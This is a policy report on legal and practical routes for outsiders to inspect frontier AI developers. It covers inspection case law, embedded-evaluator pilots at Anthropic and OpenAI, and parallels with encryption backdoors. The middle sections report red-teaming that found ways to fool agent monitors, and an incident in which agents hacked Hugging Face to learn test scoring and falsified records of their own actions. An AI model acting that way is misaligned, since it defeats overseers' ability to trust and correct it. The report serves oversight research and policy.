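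New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

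The annual audit under Illinois' SB 315 lets a professional see evidence that a written report might leave out, but the developer hires the auditor. Two Californian measures address this weakness. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, has the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI models, and gives developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Both measures let the state supervise private inspectors, but neither sends state officials into the laboratory.

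A lawsuit can give authorities more access than any of these laws. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Once a case passes its early stages, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question its staff under oath and ask to inspect its property. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI provided computers on which the newspaper's experts could search its training data. But the plaintiff first needs a plausible claim, and the judge limits the search to that claim.

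### Why agencies can demand papers so easily

The Constitution treats demanding a company's documents very differently from inspecting its premises. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In 1924 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop the FTC from going through two tobacco companies' letters in the hope of finding evidence of wrongdoing. Two later decisions largely removed that limit on demands for documents.

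In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department had subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to find out whether they were obeying the law on wages and hours. The publishers objected that the department had not shown that the law covered them. The Supreme Court held that the department could investigate whether it did. The department could demand records without probable cause to believe that anyone had broken the law, as long as Congress had authorised the inquiry, the documents were relevant and the demand was not excessively broad.

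*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) went further. The FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier judgment. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency, like a grand jury, can investigate on suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. An agency's demand must fall within its authority, be definite enough to follow, and seek reasonably relevant information.

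Under these cases, the FTC's awkward legal theory need not stop it from collecting documents, and Congress could let an agency demand incident reports, emails and activity logs from every frontier developer without any evidence of wrongdoing. However, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot, and the Court objected because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The review can be quick, and the demand can be enforced if the hotelier loses. An AI statute would need to offer developers the same chance, and could require them to preserve their logs in the meantime.

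### When an inspector needs a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Congress had violated the Fourth Amendment by allowing workplace safety inspections without warrants. The case began in 1975, when Bill Barlow, who owned a small electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector into the firm's working area without a warrant. No employee had complained, and the firm had come up through the agency's selection process.

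The warrant that the decision requires is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. A visit like the one to Barlow's is an administrative search, which checks compliance with regulations rather than looking for evidence of a crime. A judge can approve one without probable cause to suspect that particular business. The agency only has to show that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one based on the number of workers in different trades. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

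Some industries lose even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business, whose owners could expect little privacy. It allowed such inspections only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limits their time, place and scope enough to substitute for a warrant.

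In *Patel*, the Court observed that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, although they needed licences and had to follow rules on hygiene and prices, because nothing inherent in running one posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Lower courts have added other businesses, such as pharmacies and commercial trucking.

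### Trade secrets as property

A developer could also object to what happens to its secrets after officials have seen them. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. The law let the agency use the data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

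The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but the result depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as secret, so using or disclosing the data in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law stated how the EPA might use new data, so a company that chose to submit data in return for registration could not reasonably expect more protection than the law gave. Even if there was a taking, the remedy was compensation afterwards, not an order to stop the programme.

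*Monsanto* therefore poses little threat to confidential inspection. A training method keeps its value if an official reads it and locks the notes in a safe, but could lose that value if the government published it or gave it to a rival. The decision also helps a legislature that states its rules in advance, although less than it first appears, because Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data. A developer that uses a model only in-house asks the government for nothing, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. If a law forced a developer to reveal the secrets of an unreleased model to outsiders, the developer could claim that it had received nothing in return.

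### Would an AI inspection law need warrants?

Officials could collect documents and testimony without a warrant, but they would need one to enter offices or data centres unless the developer consented or frontier AI counted as closely regulated. It is less clear whether they would need a warrant to test a live model. Government testers who send prompts from their own offices do not enter anyone's premises, so the test resembles a demand for records. But they also make the company's computers produce something that did not exist before, and no Supreme Court decision settles whether that is a search.

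The government would have a serious argument that frontier AI development counts as a closely regulated industry, which can be inspected without a warrant. Under *Patel*, the danger an industry poses matters. A developer would struggle to claim that it is as safe as a hotel, the business in that case, when its experimental products have broken into outside companies and it runs filters to stop them from helping to build biological weapons. A new industry can also qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court said it would be absurd if new industries never could, and gave nuclear power as its example. Warrantless inspections might meet *Burger*'s requirement of necessity because evidence can be lost quickly. OpenAI's staff unintentionally erased the agents' message board while repairing the system that hosted it, and a training run can change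 or finish during a legal dispute.

Developers would reply that danger alone has never been enough to excuse a warrant. Many workplaces covered by *Barlow's* were dangerous, and the Court still required warrants. Mining and firearms were different because every owner accepted a dense body of rules on entering the trade. Frontier AI has only reporting duties in a few states and a presidential order that disclaims licensing. If Congress could declare the industry closely regulated in the same law that authorised the inspections, the exception would have no limit. Developers would add that their offices, unlike junkyards, hold the private conversations of millions of users, and that a judge can issue a warrant within hours without warning the company.

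Under current law, developers have the stronger case against warrantless inspections. A statute that only authorized such inspections would probably fail in court, while one that made them part of a detailed licensing system would have a fair chance. Congress could avoid that risk by requiring warrants, and would lose little by doing so. A plan to inspect every developer above a certain computing threshold once a year, in random order, should be enough to get a warrant under *Barlow's*, as should a credible report that a model has escaped.

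Resident inspectors are harder to fit into this scheme, because a warrant authorises a particular inspection, not a continuing presence. Bank examiners can stay for long periods because banks need government permission to operate and accept supervision in return. Congress could create a similar licence for frontier developers. If it instead forced them to admit private evaluators chosen by the government, it would also have to deal with *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers, though it left room for traditional health and safety inspections. Letting a developer choose its own auditor, as Illinois does, considerably weakens the takings objection, because the developer can decide whom to admit and negotiate the terms.

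## What do outsiders learn once they are inside a lab?

The best evidence of what an inspector might find comes from evaluators whom developers have agreed to let in. METR has described three such assessments from 2026, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. None lasted longer than three weeks or involved more than three evaluators, so they show what a small team can discover quickly but are only limited evidence of what a permanent inspectorate might learn.

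### Testing the monitors at Anthropic

Frontier developers use AI models to monitor their internal AI agents for misbehaviour. In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system to see where it would fail. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available for questions. METR (2026) published a short account that month and added more detailed findings in May.

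Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. The monitors missed some agent activity, and an attacker could fool them about the rest. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours, but Rein suspected that the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws.

How much these flaws mattered depended on whether the agents could exploit them. Rein showed models 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing, while a human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. The agents also knew little about how Anthropic's safeguards worked. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) within days or weeks, but to miss others. METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined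 the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

That reassurance may not last. Rein wrote that much of it relied on "security by obscurity", and expected that misaligned agents trained on the monitoring code could get away with serious attacks. The reassurance also rests on one person's study of part of the system. Rein gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and only some METR colleagues saw a redacted version. Even so, a regulator who had read only Anthropic's published report would have known what the monitors were supposed to do, but not how well they worked against a skilled attacker.

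### Two assessments at OpenAI

On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research began a similar three-week exercise at the company. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI's monitoring system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

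The pair again found new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has since told METR that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. An evaluator with a right to return could have tested the patches. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the visit, and the findings cover only the version in place by 21 July.

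While that exercise was under way, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood came to investigate the Hugging Face attack itself. They spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to:

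1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had they received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

Everything else was out of scope, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training and whether similar incidents had happened. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package service Artifactory that day. These dates excluded the German wiki, where agents had stopped posting four days before the period began, and the later stages of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

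Within those limits, OpenAI gave the evaluators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, and those the evaluators found were small and easy to spot. Even so, investigators will have to check logs they might otherwise have trusted.

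The repeat visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the evaluators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some the evaluators already had. The evaluators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Under the original plan, the investigation would have ended after two days with only the smaller selection.

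The evaluators also could not query the research prototype behind most of the attack, so they could not test how it would behave in other circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators had to request infrastructure data instead of retrieving it themselves.

The three evaluators also had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, and one summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The evaluators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

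OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning in the published version, while the private version had more than 100. The evaluators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report.

### What each kind of access can establish

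An evaluator who can only send prompts learns what a model can do and how it behaves in situations the evaluator thought to create. A model that recognises the test may behave differently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Evaluators can use this access to learn why a model acted as it did, but not whether the company's monitors would catch that behaviour in daily use. Rein had to study the monitoring system itself to judge that.

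Documents show what a company knew or believed. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received the unredacted version and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. With both, an outsider can see whether the company left out an awkward passage or ignored an internal warning.

Logs can reveal things that nobody at the company noticed, but they are often hard to understand without help. Wijk and colleagues thought a word that recurred in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Interviews can clear up such confusion and lead investigators to records they didn't know existed. Employees may be mistaken or guarded, so their accounts are most useful when investigators can compare them with the logs.

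With access to a model's weights and internal activity, an investigator can look for signs of deception that do not appear in its answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the value of this access. They simulated audits using a probe, a small neural network trained to detect a problem in another model. They varied the level of access (ℓ), the number of queries (n) and the probe's size (p), and recorded the best performance, P(ℓ, n, p), for each combination. If two combinations give the same P, an auditor can exchange one for the other, for instance by accepting less access in return for more queries.

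The value of access depended on the task:

- **Unfair treatment:** The probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups, using 4 to 100 queries at a time. Across 1,650 small models, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access.
- **Substituted answers:** The probe had to detect when a developer passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Across 1,500 small models, access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most.
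- **Lies:** The researchers used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to a single internal layer made the crucial difference, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the probe met kinds of lie it had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

The result on substituted answers matters most for an investigation prompted by suspicion, because a developer with something to hide has a reason to supply harmless answers. But the experiments were much easier than a real inquiry. Most of the models were tiny, and the researchers could train their probes on examples where they already knew the truth. They also did not measure the value of logs, documents or interviews, which produced much of what METR learned. Similar experiments could still help a regulator that must justify each demand, such as the European Commission,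 show when it needs access to a model's internals and when more queries would be enough.

### How far to trust the result

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 was best practice in January 2026, when the paper appeared. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

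At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider Levels 3 and 4 beyond current technical and organisational means, and call for research and pilots to make them achievable.

METR's assessments went deeper than most outside testing, but they could not rule out deception either. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and on a copy of the message board that OpenAI supplied. They noticed no evidence of redaction, but to be certain they would have needed an independent way to verify the logs from the moment the agents created them. Even if a court ordered a company to hand over every relevant log, the investigator might be unable to tell whether any were missing.

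### Terms for a permanent presence

Short visits also leave a company unobserved for most of the year. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, identify seven questions that an embedded assessment has to settle. They recommend that developers begin with the following terms:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
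| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
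| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protections | Terms on all four, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, under the evaluator's editorial control |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

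As embedded assessments mature, the proposal would add a government body to handle serious concerns that the company has failed to resolve. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

To protect trade secrets, a developer could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off site. It could also vet them and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the evaluators, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider should see. The evaluators would have to trust the system that wrote the summary.

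The evaluators' own security also matters, because they will become more attractive targets as they gain access to more companies' secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its online systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei said in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee level" access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

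Since its team began work at Anthropic, METR has published reviews of two parts of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the risks of automating AI research (5 November). METR had also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had a permanent team there, so these reviews alone do not show what the new access has added.

OpenAI began by publishing its expectations for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for them to examine and seven principles to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

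Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff may study OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read selected tests, safety documents and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access they request. It pays for computing but not for the assessment. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

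Transluce says the pilot does not give it "employee-level" access, though it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

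Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six working inside OpenAI will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, from training through to internal deployment. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it has already criticised them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definitive finding.

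### What a host can refuse, and what compulsion might cost

A company that volunteers for an investigation can decide which questions, dates and models it covers. OpenAI has set all three, sometimes for understandable reasons. The restriction on Transluce is the most important, because an internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public.

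An agency with legal powers could override many of these choices. It could demand logs from before 26 June, or order OpenAI to make the deactivated prototype available for testing, if the law covered the model and the demand was relevant. It could also penalise false answers. If OpenAI had wrongly told Wijk and colleagues that its transcripts were complete, the main consequence for the company would probably have been damage to its reputation. Under the EU's AI Act, a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

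But compulsion might make people less forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's researchers for their openness, and the company twice invited the evaluators back to fill gaps they had identified. An engineer questioned by a regulator would be more likely to bring a lawyer and answer only what was asked. Companies might also stop commissioning candid reports, because an agency or a plaintiff would probably demand documents like Rein's 26 pages on Anthropic and the 61 pages on OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers fear legal exposure from embedded assessments, and recommend agreeing in advance how to handle compelled disclosure. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith auditing. A legislature could go further and bar regulators from using an evaluator's report to impose a fine, but still let them demand the underlying logs.

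Voluntary access also affects what evaluators are willing to write. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about offending the company, but one who relied on staff for explanations would still want to stay on good terms with them.

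A legal power to compel access could have much of its effect even if it were rarely used. Transluce will publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. A regulator could then demand only what was refused and leave the cooperative part of the assessment alone. Companies that expected this would have less to gain from refusing.

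## What does the encryption debate say about access built in for the state?

A regulator with a right to see a developer's logs or weights still needs a way to reach them. It could send people to the developer's offices, take a copy away, or require a permanent connection that its staff can use at any time. For more than thirty years, police and intelligence agencies have asked telephone and internet companies to build permanent access into their systems. This is usually called exceptional access, a built-in means for authorities to read data that encryption otherwise protects. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it.

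### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to switch to a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The government announced this chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) describes how the chip worked and how Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, found a way around it.

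Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two parts, held by separate agencies, and neither part was any use alone. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key. The chip then sent a block of 128 bits, encrypted with a key common to all the chips, which contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits)
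- a checksum, which tied the block to that particular call (16 bits).

Agents with a warrant would record the call and its block, look up the serial number, collect the two parts of the permanent key and use them to recover the session key.

A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid block, which was meant to stop people from leaving the block out. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could verify only the block's checksum, not whether the encrypted session key was genuine. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Blaze showed that a computer could generate random blocks until one passed. The caller would then have the NSA's strong encryption, while agents who opened the block would find a meaningless session key.

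When the flaw became public in 1994, the US standards agency, NIST, replied that government researchers had known of the possibility and accepted it, because evading the system would take a user "substantial time and trouble". The flaw let a user appear to comply while giving the government nothing, though it did not let a thief listen to anyone's calls. A regulator faces a similar risk of false compliance when it relies on data that a developer's own systems send it.

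Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, because the database of keys would have been a very attractive target and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. By the end of the decade the government had given up. Blaze adds that police had coped. Investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of those six. Those figures predate the spread of phones and messaging services that encrypt by default, so they are weak evidence about what police need now.

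### Wiretaps built into telephone networks

Congress took a different approach to telephone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required them to design their networks so that they could carry out court-ordered wiretaps. It mostly exempts encryption, since a company has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Other countries made similar demands, and manufacturers began to include wiretapping functions in their standard equipment.

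In Greece, intruders used wiretapping software built into a phone network against the government. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from testimony to the Greek parliament. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece installed an upgrade from its supplier, Ericsson, that included software for copying calls. Vodafone had not bought the companion program, which let staff enter each authorised wiretap and kept a record for auditors. In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, someone secretly altered 29 modules of the software so that it could tap calls without that program.

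The intruders copied the calls of about 100 people to a set of other mobile phones. They listened, or could have listened, to the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the American embassy. The tapping lasted about seven months and was discovered only because the rogue software interfered with text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Vodafone immediately removed the software, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost some of the access logs in an upgrade. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible.

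The tapping was much harder to detect without an audit record. With the companion program, an auditor could have compared the active wiretaps with the authorised ones and found about 100 too many. This is a strong argument for keeping an independent log whenever the European Commission makes a developer switch off its own.

The evidence from the United States is less clear-cut. In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), CALEA systems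 handle orders for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, among others. A spy who could read those orders might learn which other spies the FBI had found.

Early press reports presented the wiretap systems as the hackers' main objective. Officials corrected this in December, calling them "one of several targets" (The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*). Officials have not said that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and American networks had plenty of other weaknesses. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that a study commissioned by CISA had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022, and that the agency withheld it for four years. Salt Typhoon later breached at least nine large providers. The case therefore shows that a wiretap system is valuable to an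 intruder already inside the network, but not that it let the intruder in.

Salt Typhoon also shows that a government can require access without ensuring that anyone secures it. The Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards after the breaches and then withdrew them. In September 2026 senators from both parties proposed voluntary standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that federal officials had responded to Salt Typhoon by recommending that Americans use encrypted communications.

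### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even when a court orders it to. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys and can comply.

In February 2025 the press reported that the British government had given Apple a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators, and that it covered customers around the world. That month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, in the United Kingdom. American officials objected to the order, and President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a second one, believed to cover only the United Kingdom, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple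 technical capability notice* (2026).

Apple challenged the order, as did the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the notice existed (Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal found that the government had not shown that confirmation would harm national security, partly because officials had evidently authorised briefings to newspapers. It kept the notice's contents secret and did not decide whether the notice was lawful. A hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

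A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to let police into a criminal's home. But a warrant for one house does not affect the locks on any other. In Britain, new customers still cannot turn the feature on and existing users will eventually have to turn it off, even though the great majority of them will never interest investigators.

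### Why security researchers object

In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), a group of fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, set out the classic case against exceptional access. They accept that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance orders, but object to making every company redesign its products to guarantee that such orders succeed. They give three main reasons.

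Building in access for the state makes a program more complex, and each new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers did not foresee. A feature that gives police secret access is also harder to test because its use is meant to go unnoticed. A general mandate would require hundreds of thousands of developers around the world to build such a feature correctly. Even the few specialised manufacturers of telephone equipment struggled to do this. When the NSA examined switches built to meet wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing.

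Built-in access also makes whoever holds the keys to everyone's data the best target for attackers. Security engineers normally protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that police want data too quickly for this to be practical. Many services now use a fresh key for each exchange and then delete it, a practice called forward secrecy, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A permanent key for the authorities would undo that protection. The paper's example of a badly guarded central store is the US Office of Personnel Management, from which hackers took the sensitive personnel records of many federal agencies.

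The last reason is that other governments would demand the same access. The paper's example is a British company whose messaging app has users in China, and which might have to let in the Chinese police too. Once a company has built the mechanism for one government, it can no longer tell another that none exists. Somebody would have to decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part, and no existing institution could make that decision for everyone.

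These points support placing the burden of proof on officials, who had asked for access in general terms without specifying a system that anyone could test. Abelson and colleagues urged legislators to reject such proposals until officials specified one. The paper does not prove that every design must fail. Its case is strongest against a universal mandate and weaker against a narrow scheme whose details are public.

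### Attempts to narrow the demand

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, tried to meet some of these objections. They accepted that investigators could not expect to succeed every time, that governments should not have unfettered access to users' data, and that any scheme should preserve the trust between a company and its customers. They also called for transparency. Martin notes that they expected the details of any scheme to become public anyway, and did not think criminals would simply move to other services.

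In their example, which needed no master key, a messaging company would add an investigator to a suspect's conversation as a participant whom the others could not see. The messages would remain encrypted, and the company would act separately for each warrant. In an open letter in 2019, Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and many civil society groups replied that the company would have to lie to its users about who was in the conversation. Users who could not trust that information would lose much of what encryption was supposed to give them, and a hacker who took over the mechanism could join conversations too.

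A group of former officials, academics and industry specialists convened by the Carnegie Endowment narrowed the question further. Its 2019 report, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*, set aside messages in transit and concentrated on phones that police already had. A remote hacker would gain little from a mechanism that worked only on a phone in the user's hands. The report proposed tests that any scheme should pass. For example, the means of opening one phone should be useless for opening another, and each use should leave a record that an auditor could check.

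The group did not endorse a design, and Abelson and colleagues had already identified difficulties with phones. A manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of police forces and guard the necessary keys for years. But the group asked exactly what investigators needed to reach and whether they could reach it only in person, and that method is useful for AI.

### Does the argument apply to AI developers?

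Apple had to change its service in Britain because it could not read the data that the government wanted. AI developers can already read their own weights, code and logs, so investigators only need the developer to give them access, and nobody has to weaken the encryption that protects this material. The spokesperson's comparison with entering a house therefore fits an inspection of an AI laboratory better than it fits the order to Apple.

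That difference does not make every form of access safe. Abelson and colleagues also applied their warning to unencrypted data, because police had asked social networks for fast, automated access to users' information. They pointed out that Chinese hackers had broken into Google and reached its database of surveillance targets. A permanent connection from a regulator's office to a developer's logs would be similar, and the developer would have no control over the regulator's security.

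An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how an attacker can exploit another party's weakness. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. They got in through business software that Anthropic used. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

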